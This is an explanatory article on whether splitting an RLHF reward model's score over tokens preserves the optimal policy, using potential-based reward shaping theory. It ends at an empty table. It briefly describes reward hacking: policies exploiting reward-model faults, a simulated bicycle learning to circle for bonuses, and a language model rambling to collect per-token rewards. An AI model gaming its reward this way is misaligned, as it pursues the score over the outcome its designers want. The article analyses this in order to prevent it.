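# Potential-based reward shaping as a guarantee for redistributed token rewards

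## One score for a whole response, and why it is split over tokens

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses to the same prompt, a second model learns from those comparisons to score any response, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. OpenAI established this procedure in 2022 with a model called InstructGPT and, as Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), used nearly the same one for the first ChatGPT.

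A language model's response receives one score, after it is complete. Several groups of researchers have proposed dividing that score among the response's tokens (the words and word fragments the model produces one at a time) so that the model learns faster. The division is harmless only if the model that does best under the divided rewards also does best under the single score.

### How the reward model learns to score

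The second model is the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI made the one for InstructGPT. Hired labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The researchers then took a language model, removed the layer that turns its internal state into a next word, and trained it to output a single number that is higher for the preferred response in each pair.

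The training rests on a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. If response A scores r_A and response B scores r_B, then

P(a labeler prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 between the scores means even odds. A gap of 1 means about 73 percent of judgements should favour A, and a gap of 2 means about 88 percent should. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible.

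The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would change no prediction, and neither would adding a different constant for each prompt, because labelers compare responses to the same prompt. A score of 0.8 is therefore meaningful only relative to the score of another response to that prompt. (OpenAI set the arbitrary level by shifting all scores so that example answers written by labelers averaged zero.) The labelers also compared only finished responses. A reward model will return a number for half a sentence, but the labelers' rankings do not directly determine what that number should be.

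### Text generation as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning deals with agents that act step by step, such as a program playing a board game or a language model generating text. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), one of the proposals for dividing the score, uses the prompt "Was Walt Disney the original creator of Mickey Mouse?" Suppose the language model answers "Yes, he was". Ignoring the comma, this is four tokens: "Yes", "he", "was" and a stop token, which marks the end of the response. Suppose also that the reward model gives the finished answer 0.8, the score *RED* uses for its own, longer version.

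The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. The action is the choice of the next token, and the transition appends that token to the prefix. If the model chooses "Yes" as its first token, the next state is always the question followed by "Yes", so chance enters only through the choice of token. The process ends when the model chooses the stop token or the response reaches a length limit. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) set this limit at the full context window, the most text the model can take in at once. They also point out that the state has to be the whole prefix, because a single word such as "was" leaves out most of what a sensible choice of the next token depends on. Since a prefix contains its own history, there is exactly one way to reach it.

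The policy is the language model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token after each prefix. When the prefix is just the question, the policy might give "Yes" a probability of 0.5 and "No" 0.2, with the other 0.3 spread over the rest of the vocabulary.

Every step can carry a reward, which is just a number. The return of a response is the sum of its rewards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward once for each step of delay. For the four tokens of the example,

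return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃.

A reward of 0.8 on the fourth token adds 0.8 to the return at γ = 1, where there is no discounting, and 0.9³ × 0.8, or about 0.58, at γ = 0.9. Lambert notes that RLHF usually sets γ to 1 because people judged the response as a whole, and every token is part of it. A token's reward-to-go is the same kind of sum, starting at that token, so for "was" it is r₂ + γr₃.

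An optimal policy is one whose expected return, averaged over prompts and over the responses the policy might produce, is as high as any policy can reach. It is optimal only according to the reward model's scores. Those scores have faults, and a policy optimized without constraint tends to exploit them.

For that reason RLHF adds a charge for straying. A frozen copy of the language model from before the reinforcement learning serves as the reference model, and the KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) charges the policy for moving its token probabilities away from those of the reference. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives the usual form. Each token costs

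β × (log of its probability under the policy − log of its probability under the reference),

where β sets the strength of the charge. With β = 0.05, a value from that work, a policy that has raised the probability of "Yes" from 0.5 to 0.8 pays 0.05 × log 1.6, or about 0.02, whenever it produces "Yes" at that prefix. A token that has become less likely earns a small refund, but the average over the policy's choices is never below zero. Once the KL penalty is in force, the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return after the charge.

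One can also treat the whole response as a single action with a single reward, as OpenAI did in framing InstructGPT's training. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) points out that this view agrees with the token-level view when γ = 1, since the divergence between policy and reference over whole responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. The algorithm still optimises token by token even though the reward is for the whole response, which *From r to Q* (2024) calls an "interesting contradiction".

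### The whole score on the last token

The standard way to join the two is a sparse reward, which gives the reward model's whole score to the last token and zero to every other token, apart from the KL penalty. In the example, "Yes", "he" and "was" get zero, and the stop token gets 0.8.

Li and colleagues object that "Yes" matters most to the score yet receives a reward of zero. Its reward is zero, but it still gets a learning signal. Most RLHF uses policy-gradient algorithms, which sample a response and then raise or lower the probability of each token in it. They usually base this change on the token's reward-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from that token onward, because a token cannot influence what came before it. Under the sparse reward at γ = 1, the reward-to-go of "Yes" is 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.8 = 0.8. Before any KL penalty, the other three tokens also have a reward-to-go of 0.8,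 so the signal does not distinguish the decisive token from the idle ones.

This is the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which actions produced an outcome when the outcome comes late and all at once. Suppose the policy first produces "Yes, he was" and scores 0.8, then produces "Yes, he was, in 1950" and scores −0.4 because the date is wrong. The opening "Yes" was right both times, but the first sample raises its probability and the second lowers it because of a mistake made several tokens later. Such effects average out only over many samples, and only then is it clear that "Yes" was a good choice. In statistical terms, the estimate has high variance, so training needs either many samples per update or small, cautious steps.

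Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, is a partial remedy, because a token then gets positive credit only when the result is better than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains an extra network to estimate the return still to come at each prefix, so different tokens can receive different credit. But that network must learn from the same late scores. Some simpler algorithms drop this network, compare each response with others to the same prompt, and give every token in a response the same credit. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) calls this a crude approximation that still works when responses are short.

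Many responses are no longer short. Zhang puts a typical response in early RLHF at about 500 tokens, and solutions to hard competition mathematics at 10,000 to more than 30,000. These solutions usually earn their reward from an automatic check of the final answer rather than a model of human preferences, but they still receive only one number for thousands of choices. The survey counts 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 whose main purpose is to assign credit better.

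Sparse rewards do work, and InstructGPT and many later models were trained with them. Critics mainly promise that splitting the reward over tokens will make training faster and more stable. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *SCAR* that a policy trained on sparse rewards may settle on something worse than the best available. That claim is about where training stops in practice, not about which policy is optimal. The KL penalty does reach every token, but as Chan and colleagues observe, it contains no information about how to raise the score.

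### Three ways to split 0.8

A redistribution, or split, replaces the sparse reward with rewards on many tokens, all derived from the same reward model. It needs no new human judgements. Three proposals split the reward in very different ways.

Li and colleagues run the reward model on each successive prefix and give each token the change in score it brings. Suppose the question alone scores 0 and the prefixes ending in "Yes", "he", "was" and the stop token score 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. Then "he" receives 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.

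Cao and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. They score versions of the finished response with some pieces blanked out, and give each piece a reward equal to the average difference its presence makes to the score. In longer responses the pieces are phrases or sentences, to keep the number of versions manageable.

Chan and colleagues divide the score using attention weights from the reward model's last layer. These weights determine how much each token's internal representation contributes to the representation from which the model computes the score. The method rescales the weights to add up to 1 over the response and gives each token that share of the score. A token with a rescaled weight of 0.5 receives half of the 0.8.

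The table compares the three schemes with the sparse reward. The numbers are invented and show each scheme in its pure form. All three papers also allow blending the split reward with the sparse reward in an adjustable proportion.

| Token | Sparse reward | Prefix-score differences (Li and colleagues) | Shapley values (Cao and colleagues) | Attention weights (Chan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
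| "Yes" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "he" | 0 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| "was" | 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| stop token | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Every column adds up to 0.8, so at γ = 1 this response has the same return under all four, but the rewards-to-go differ. For "was", the reward-to-go is 0.80 under the sparse reward, 0.40 with prefix-score differences, 0.35 with Shapley values and 0.32 with attention weights. An algorithm that learns from rewards-to-go will therefore make different updates depending on the column. Redistribution is meant to change the updates, because the earlier a useful token receives its share of the reward, the less its credit depends on chance events later in the response.

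Token rewards can also teach the model to prefer worse responses. Suppose each token earned a reward of 0.1 on top of the score. "Yes, he was" would then return 1.2, while a rambling forty-token answer that the reward model scores at only 0.2 would return 4.2. The best policy under the new rewards would ramble, so more training would make the problem worse, and faster learning would make it appear sooner.

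All three papers claim that their splits carry no such risk and that a policy optimal for the split rewards is also optimal for the original ones. Chan and colleagues and Li and colleagues both cite a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell about which changes to a reward leave the optimal policy unchanged. Cao and colleagues state the result as a theorem about their own scheme. But the three splits are calculated differently, and a table in which one response keeps its total doesn't prove the claim for every response, every discount factor and every way a response can end. We therefore still need to establish when splitting the score leaves the best policy unchanged.

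## The 1999 theorem and what it says about text generation

Badly chosen extra rewards led programs to learn the wrong behaviour long before anyone used such rewards on language models. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a program to learn to balance a simulated bicycle while also learning to ride it to a particular place. An untrained program rarely reaches the place by luck, so they also rewarded the program for moving towards it, but did not penalise it for moving away. The program learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around its starting point, according to a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned the bonus on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

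Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions with the goal just past the last one. Every move earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. Each move forward also earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then earn (3 − 1) − 1 = 1 together, so a rider who keeps moving back and forth eventually collects more than the reward for reaching the goal.

Adding rewards to guide a learner is called reward shaping, after the psychologist B. F. Skinner's method of training a rat to push a lever by rewarding any movement towards it. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) reproduced the bicycle's failure on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The agent started in the corner opposite the goal and earned a bonus of 1 for each move right or down. Over 100 episodes it got worse at reaching the goal, because it had found a loop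 that earned bonuses. When the researchers converted the same bonuses into the form described below, the agent learned faster than one given no bonuses.

A language model cannot circle back to an earlier state, since every token makes the prefix longer. But the forty-token answer that earned 0.1 per token in the previous section benefited from the same flaw, because the bonus rewarded activity whether or not it made progress.

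### The theorem and its conditions

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Their setting is the Markov decision process, which has the states, actions, rewards and discount factor described earlier but also lets chance decide which state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward for that step is R(s, a, s′). A bonus F is potential-based if there is a function Φ, the potential, that gives each state a number such that

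F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If F is potential-based, R and R + F have the same optimal policies.

At γ = 1 the theorem needs extra conditions, because the rewards of an endless process might add up to infinity. The process must have an absorbing state, which it cannot leave and where the reward is always zero. Every policy must reach that state with probability 1 from any starting state. The absorbing state's potential should also be zero. If there is only one absorbing state, any potential function can meet this last condition by adding the same constant to every potential, which doesn't change the differences between them.

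In Klassen's row, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal would work (or −9, −6, −3, 0 and 0, to put the goal at zero). A step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now brings an extra penalty of 3. Going forward and back therefore gives a total of −2, as it did without any bonus.

Text generation meets these conditions because the length limit forces every response to end, and a finished response receives no further reward. However, Ng and colleagues assume a single end state, whereas every finished response is a different string of tokens. To apply the theorem at γ = 1, we have to treat all finished responses as one end state with one potential.

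The guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies is older than the 1999 paper. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes from 2025, traces it to 1975 work by Porteus, who called it the transformation method. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, which is the part of the result people most easily misread.

### Why the bonuses cancel

Take a response of T tokens that starts from the prompt s₀ and passes through the prefixes s₁, s₂ and so on until it ends in s_T. The bonuses add to its return

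[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the response reaches that prefix and a minus sign when it moves on. Both terms are multiplied by the same power of γ, so they cancel, which makes this a telescoping sum. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares it to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points depends on the points and not on the route.

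The choice of Φ hardly matters. The table uses arbitrary potentials for the response "Yes, he was", with γ = 1 and a terminal potential (the value of Φ after the response ends) of zero.

| Token | Φ before the token | Φ after the token | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| "he" | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| "was" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| stop token | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Total | | | −0.3 |

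Suppose the model answers "No" and stops, and the prefix ending in "No" has a potential of −0.5. The two bonuses are −0.8 and 0.5, which again total −0.3. Any other response to this question would also lose 0.3, because the potential is 0.3 at the question and zero at the end. Since all responses lose the same amount, their order cannot change.

Shaping also preserves the ranking of policies. A policy's expected return is an average over prompts and responses, and the policy doesn't affect the prompts, so shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average of Φ(prompt). This matters more in practice than the invariance of the optimal policy alone, because no real training run reaches the optimum. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best possible return under the shaped rewards also falls 0.05 short under the original ones, and the best policy a given network can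 represent is the same before and after shaping.

The argument fails if the terminal potential differs between responses. If γ is below 1, it also fails for a fixed non-zero terminal potential, because γ^T depends on the length of the response. Later sections cover both problems.

### The same result, one token at a time

The telescoping sum compares complete responses. Klassen sets out another proof, which compares the possible next tokens at a single prefix. It uses the Q-function: Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The optimal Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation, which in text generation, where the next prefix is certain, reads

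Q(s, a) = R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′),

with the maximum taken over the next token a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = R(s, a, s′) + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max [Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)].

The term in the first pair of square brackets is the bonus F. So the function Q − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation for the reward R + F. That equation has only one solution under the theorem's conditions, and hence

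Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

where Q′ is the optimal Q-function with shaping. Since Φ(s) does not depend on the action, the best action under Q is also the best under Q′. If "Yes" has a Q-value of 0.8 after the question and "No" has 0.1, shaping with the potentials in the table changes these to 0.5 and −0.2. "Yes" is still ahead by 0.7.

The same identity holds for the Q-function of any fixed policy, optimal or not. *Reward Shaping* proves this for tasks of limited length by working backwards from the last step, which suits text well.

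Potential-based shaping also acts like a baseline in policy-gradient training. For "was", the reward-to-go is 0.8 without shaping and 0.7 + (−0.9 + 0.8) = 0.6 with the bonuses from the table. The difference of 0.2 is the potential at the prefix where the model chose "was", and any other token chosen there would have its reward-to-go reduced by the same amount. Shaping can therefore make the learning signal less noisy, but it doesn't change which tokens the signal favours on average.

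Some potentials are far more useful than others. Ng and colleagues suggest choosing a Φ that approximates V(s), the best expected return available from state s. An approximation is needed because anyone who knew V exactly would already have solved the task. In one of their grid experiments, where a move succeeded four times out of five and otherwise went in a random direction, they estimated V as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. If Φ were exactly V, the best action in every state would earn a shaped reward of zero on average, and every other action would earn less. In text generation, the penalty for a mistake would then fall on the token where the model made it.

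### Shaping as a starting guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that a potential-based bonus adds little to Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step, the algorithm moves the old estimate part of the way towards the sum of the reward just received and the discounted estimate for the best next action.

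Wiewiora compared two learners. One starts with a table of Q-values and receives potential-based bonuses. The other receives no bonuses, but starts with the same table with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. If both go through the same sequence of experiences, they make identical changes to their tables at every step. The proof is by induction. If the accumulated changes have been equal so far, the extra Φ(s′) and Φ(s) in the second learner's table add the same amount to its next update as the bonus adds to the first learner's.

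The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so the learners also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state. Nearly all the usual rules do this, including always taking the action with the highest Q-value and choosing at random with a preference for actions with higher Q-values. Potential-based shaping therefore acts as a first guess about how good each state is, which experience gradually corrects.

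The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the ranking of policies, but not that learning is fast, and a bad guess can slow it down. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where an agent has to find a goal. The time needed to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial Q-values are too low, but grows only polynomially if they are too high, at least where actions have deterministic outcomes.

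Wiewiora's theorem does not apply directly to PPO, which keeps no table of Q-values, but part of the algebra carries over. PPO computes a token's credit from the reward plus the discounted value estimate for the next prefix, minus the estimate for the current one. Adding a potential-based bonus to that expression has the same effect as adding Φ to both value estimates. The two procedures may diverge once the value network starts learning, because adjusting one of the network's estimates also changes others.

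### What "necessary" means

Harutyunyan and colleagues describe the potential-based form as both necessary and sufficient for leaving the best policy unchanged. This does not imply that every other token reward must damage a language model.

The lecture notes *Inverse RL* state the converse: if the bonus F is not potential-based, there are transition probabilities and a reward function for which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. Every such bonus can therefore make the learned policy suboptimal in some environment, but the theorem does not establish whether this happens in the task at hand. Ng and colleagues note this limit in their abstract, writing that other transformations may yield suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". Harutyunyan and colleagues use a footnote to limit the claim to cases where nothing is known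 about how the environment behaves.

In text generation, we know exactly how the environment behaves, because each chosen token is added to the end of the prefix. Jenner and colleagues point out that the original converse instead assumes any action might lead from any state to any other, and they prove a stronger version. For γ below 1, their version requires only that an agent can control which of the possible next states it enters. Text satisfies this, since each token leads to a different prefix. But their result still concerns bonuses that are safe for all possible base rewards, whatever scores the reward model gives.

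A bonus that is not potential-based can change the optimal policy under one reward model and leave it unchanged under another. Suppose such a bonus adds 0.1 more to response A than to response B. If a reward model scores B 0.05 above A and everything else far lower, the bonus makes A the best response instead of B, so it is unsafe for that reward model. But if the actual reward model scores A at 0.8 and every other response below 0.5, A is still the best response after an extra 0.1. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy is then unchanged.

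*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given discounted task. Potential-based shaping is only one kind among them. A method that splits a score over tokens can therefore fall outside the 1999 theorem without being harmful, but some other argument has to show that it is safe.

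### One path to every prefix

In most tasks it is hard for a bonus to be potential-based. For example, the bicycle can collect bonuses during a lap and return to the same spot. No potential can produce those bonuses, because it would have to be higher at that spot after the lap than before, and a potential has only one value at each spot.

Text has no such loops, and only one sequence of tokens leads to any given prefix. This makes it possible to construct a potential for any causal token reward, meaning one that depends only on the prefix and the token just chosen. Let f be such a reward, to be added on top of the existing ones, and take γ = 1. Set the potential of the prompt to zero, and set the potential of every other prefix to the sum of the added rewards on the way there. The potential then rises by f with each token, so

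f = Φ(next prefix) − Φ(current prefix).

With discounting, the rule Φ(next prefix) = (Φ(current prefix) + f) / γ does the same job.

Every causal token reward therefore looks potential-based until the response ends, including the one that made the model ramble. For a bonus of 0.1 per token, Φ is 0.1 times the number of tokens so far. The formula holds at every step, but the bonus is still harmful. Its potential is 0.4 at the end of "Yes, he was" and 4.0 at the end of the forty-token answer, whereas the theorem allows only one value for the end state.

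So in text generation the whole guarantee depends on how the sum comes out at the end. The theorem covers a causal token reward exactly when

the added rewards sum to the same amount for every response to a given prompt.

If the bonus is potential-based with a terminal potential of zero, the added rewards telescope to −Φ(prompt) for every response. Conversely, if the added rewards always sum to an amount C that depends only on the prompt, the potential can start at −C instead of zero and accumulate as before. It then reaches zero at the end of every response, as the theorem requires. When γ is below 1, the same condition applies to the discounted sum.

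In a redistribution, the reward added to each token is the new reward minus the sparse one. For the prefix-score differences in the previous section's table, the additions are 0.5, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7, which sum to zero. If the additions sum to zero for every response, the theorem applies with C = 0.

The derivation requires the rewards to be causal. A hindsight token reward might give "Yes" 0.4 when a good answer follows and 0.1 when a bad one does, but the prefix ending in "Yes" can have only one potential. Equal totals can still preserve the ranking of responses in that case, but because of return equivalence, which the section on Shapley-value splits explains.

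Jenner and colleagues come close to this derivation in an appendix. They consider a walk along the integers that leaves zero in one direction and never turns back, so at most one path connects any two points. Every reward function then trivially gives the same return to any two finite paths with the same start and end, because they are the same path. They note that this agreement is not much help, because the walks to the left and to the right can still have very different returns. Likewise, two responses with different first tokens can have very different returns.

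*From r to Q* applies the theorem to language models. It defines two token rewards as equivalent if they differ by Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) for some potential Φ, and cites Ng and colleagues for the claim that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. The definition puts no condition on the potential at the end of a response. On its own, it would make any two causal token rewards equivalent, even if one rewards good answers and the other rewards bad ones. The paper's main theorem adds the missing condition for the potential it uses by setting the value of all finished responses to zero.

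### What survives the KL penalty

The KL penalty changes which policy is optimal, and the new optimum usually spreads its probability over many responses. At γ = 1, where charging whole responses amounts to the same as charging single tokens, the policy π has to maximise, for a given prompt,

the average, over responses drawn from π, of score − β log(π / π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model's probability for the response. The solution is

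π*(response) = π_ref(response) × exp(score / β) / Z.

Z is a number that depends only on the prompt and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of π*, the quantity to maximise is β log Z minus β times the divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the optimum.

Adding a constant C to the score of every response to a prompt multiplies each exponential and the normalizer Z by exp(C / β), so the policy doesn't change. A potential-based bonus with a terminal potential of zero adds such a constant, so the guarantee still holds with the KL penalty.

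Rescaling the scores, unlike adding a constant to them, changes the optimal policy when there is a KL penalty. Suppose the reference model gives "Yes, he was" and "No" a probability of one half each, their scores are 0.8 and 0.3, and the penalty coefficient β is 0.5. The optimal policy then makes "Yes, he was" exp(0.5 / 0.5), or about 2.7, times as likely as "No", which gives it a probability of 73 percent. Adding 5 to both scores leaves that probability unchanged. Doubling both scores raises the factor to about 7.4 and the probability to 88 percent, just as halving β would. Ng and colleagues list multiplication by a positive number among the harmless transformations, which is correct when there is no KL penalty. With the penalty, a scheme that kept the sparse reward and added token rewards summing to the full score would double every response's score and let the policy move further from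 the reference model.

The argument also works token by token. *From r to Q* gives the probability of a token under the optimal policy as exp((Q − V) / β), where Q and V now include the penalty. Shaping lowers both by Φ(current prefix), so their difference and the token's probability stay the same. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, reach the same conclusion for soft Q-learning, a related method that rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied.

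Rearranging the formula gives a link back to the ideal potential. For each token, *From r to Q* derives

β log(π* / π_ref) = reward + V(next prefix) − V(current prefix).

The right-hand side is the original reward shaped with V as the potential. A policy that is optimal under the KL penalty therefore already contains token rewards of the kind the theorem covers, which can be recovered by comparing its token probabilities with the reference model's. The researchers tried this on a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, after inserting a wrong salary and a wrong job level into the summary. The token rewards from a policy trained directly on human comparisons identified both errors. The researchers present this as a qualitative check on selected examples, so it provides little evidence of how reliably the method locates errors.

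In RLHF with a KL penalty and γ = 1, equal sums for all responses to a prompt are both necessary and sufficient to preserve the optimal policy, whatever the reward model. The converse alone did not establish that necessity. With the penalty, two sets of scores lead to the same optimal policy only if they differ by a constant for each prompt, at least among responses to which the reference model gives some probability. For example, adding 0.1 to the score of the response that was already best does not change the optimal policy without the penalty, but with it, the addition multiplies that response's odds against every other response by exp(0.1 / β), or about 7.4 at β = 0.05.

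## Differences between prefix scores: a split the theorem covers

*RED* sets each token's reward to the change that token makes in the reward model's score. A reward model processes text from left to right and computes an internal state at each token, but normally only the last state goes through the final layer, which outputs the score. Li and colleagues apply that layer at every token, so one pass over the finished response scores every prefix without retraining the model.

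For a three-token response, the prompt alone might score 0.5, the next two prefixes 1.2 and 0.7, and the finished response 2.0. The differences between successive scores give the three tokens rewards of 0.7, −0.5 and 1.3.

### RED as shaping of the sparse reward

To compare these rewards with the theorem, we add a potential-based bonus to the sparse reward, with γ = 1. The potential Φ of each prefix is its score, and Φ is zero once the response has ended.

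| Token | Sparse reward | Φ before | Φ after | Bonus | Sparse reward + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| second | 0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| stop token | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | 1.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | | | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The last column contains exactly RED's rewards, and the same would be true for any other scores. Before the last token, the sparse reward is zero and the bonus is the change in score. At the last token, the sparse reward is the final score and the bonus is minus the score of the preceding prefix. RED is therefore potential-based shaping of the sparse reward, and the 1999 theorem covers it.

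The potential must be zero at the end of the response. This is easy to miss because the reward model gives the finished response a score, 2.0, which looks like its natural potential. Li and colleagues name the prefix score as their potential and don't mention the end of the response. With a terminal potential of 2.0, the last bonus would be 1.3 and the response would earn 3.5 in total, which is twice its score, minus the prompt's score. Doubling every score weakens the KL penalty, as the previous section showed. RED avoids this because its differences replace the sparse reward instead of adding to it.

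Suppose a second response to the same prompt has only two tokens, with a score of −0.4 after the first and 1.6 after the second. Its tokens receive rewards of −0.9 and 2.0, which total 1.1. The first response's rewards total 1.5, so the gap is 0.4, the same as between the final scores of 2.0 and 1.6. The −0.4 cancels in the sum, so its value doesn't affect the total. Redistribution only subtracts the prompt's score of 0.5 from each response's total, so the optimal policy stays the same with or without a KL penalty.

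Li and colleagues also allow a mixture, with a weight w on RED's rewards and 1 − w on the sparse reward. The return is then

final score − w × score of the bare prompt.

At w = 0.5 the two responses receive 1.75 and 1.35, again 0.4 apart. Mixing is equivalent to shaping with w times the prefix score as the potential, so the theorem covers every value of w. The researchers used w = 1 in almost all experiments, and 0.5 for summarisation with their two newer base models.

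Setting the prompt's potential to zero removes the leftover prompt score. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) does this for whole conversations, with one reward per turn instead of per token. The potential is zero at the start and end of the conversation. Each turn's reward is the change in potential, except the last turn's, which is the conversation's score minus the rewards already given. In the three-token example, subtracting the prompt's 0.5 from each prefix score before the last token would give rewards of 0.7, −0.5 and 1.8, which add up to the full 2.0.

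### The published arguments

Li and colleagues support their argument with both the 1999 theorem and return equivalence. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) developed the latter idea in *RUDDER* for tasks in which rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them. Two decision processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. Return-equivalent processes therefore have the same optimal policies.

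RED does not quite meet this definition, because the response in the example returns 1.5 instead of 2.0. Li and colleagues notice the discrepancy and address it by citing the result, derived in the previous section, that under a KL penalty two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy. *RUDDER*'s argument allows the discrepancy even without a KL penalty, because Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that it still works if one process's expected returns are an order-preserving function of the other's, and subtracting the average prompt score preserves the order.

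The appendix to *RED* contains a proof about advantages. The advantage of a token is its Q-value minus V, the expected return at that prefix under the current policy, so it measures how much better the token is than the policy's average choice. Shaping lowers both quantities by the potential of the prefix:

(Q − Φ) − (V − Φ) = Q − V.

Policy-gradient methods depend on rewards only through advantages, so shaping leaves their exact updates unchanged. The algebra is right, but Li and colleagues treat Q′ = Q − Φ as part of the definition of potential-based shaping. It is a consequence of the definition, and it holds only if the terminal potential is zero. If the terminal potential were the final score, the shaped Q-value would be 2Q − Φ and every advantage would double. RED's actual rewards meet the zero-potential condition, so the conclusion is still correct.

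The proof also implies that RED would not help an algorithm that uses exact advantages, since its updates would be the same with or without RED. Li and colleagues write that unchanged advantages allow faster convergence, but this does not follow. Any speedup has to come from the estimates that real training uses in place of exact advantages.

RED's rewards are Markovian, although Li and colleagues claim otherwise. A reward is Markovian if the current state, the action and the next state determine it. Li and colleagues reason that RED's rewards violate this because each depends on two prefixes, the current one and the one before. But the longer prefix contains the shorter. Deleting the last token of "Yes, he was" gives "Yes, he", so anyone who knows the prefix and the chosen token can compute both scores. The reward is therefore also a causal token reward. Li and colleagues also write that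 the rewards depend on the complete sequence, which is wrong for the same reason. The first token in the example earns 0.7 whatever comes after it.

The label makes more sense in *RUDDER*, where a state might be a position on a grid that doesn't record how the agent got there. The best redistribution there depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones, a property Arjona-Medina and colleagues call second-order Markov. A prefix already includes the previous state and action. The mistake is harmless for RED, but if a reward did depend on later tokens, it would not be potential-based and the theorem would not apply.

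### Shaping as a baseline

The effect on learning is clearest in the reward-to-go. From any token onward, RED's rewards telescope to

final score − score of the prefix where the policy chose the token.

The three tokens in the example have rewards-to-go of 1.5, 0.8 and 1.3, compared with 2.0 each under the sparse reward. The amount subtracted from 2.0 depends only on the prefix, so it acts as a baseline.

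REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, samples a response and changes the policy's parameters by the gradient of each token's log-probability times the token's reward-to-go. Subtracting a number b(s) from every reward-to-go at prefix s changes the average update at that prefix by −b(s) times

Σ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible next tokens a. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients cancel. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove the same identity for a different token reward, the log-probability that a model fine-tuned on example answers gives to each token. They show that this is a shaped reward whose potential is the model's own value function, and that the potential has no effect on the average REINFORCE update.

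Suppose that after the first token of the example, the policy is equally likely to choose token A, which leads to the response that scores 2.0, or token B, which leads to one that scores 0.4. If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of A against B, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The table shows how the baseline changes the update from a single sample, using three scores for the current prefix. The first row is the sparse reward, which is equivalent to a prefix score of zero.

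| Prefix score | Update after sampling A | Update after sampling B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
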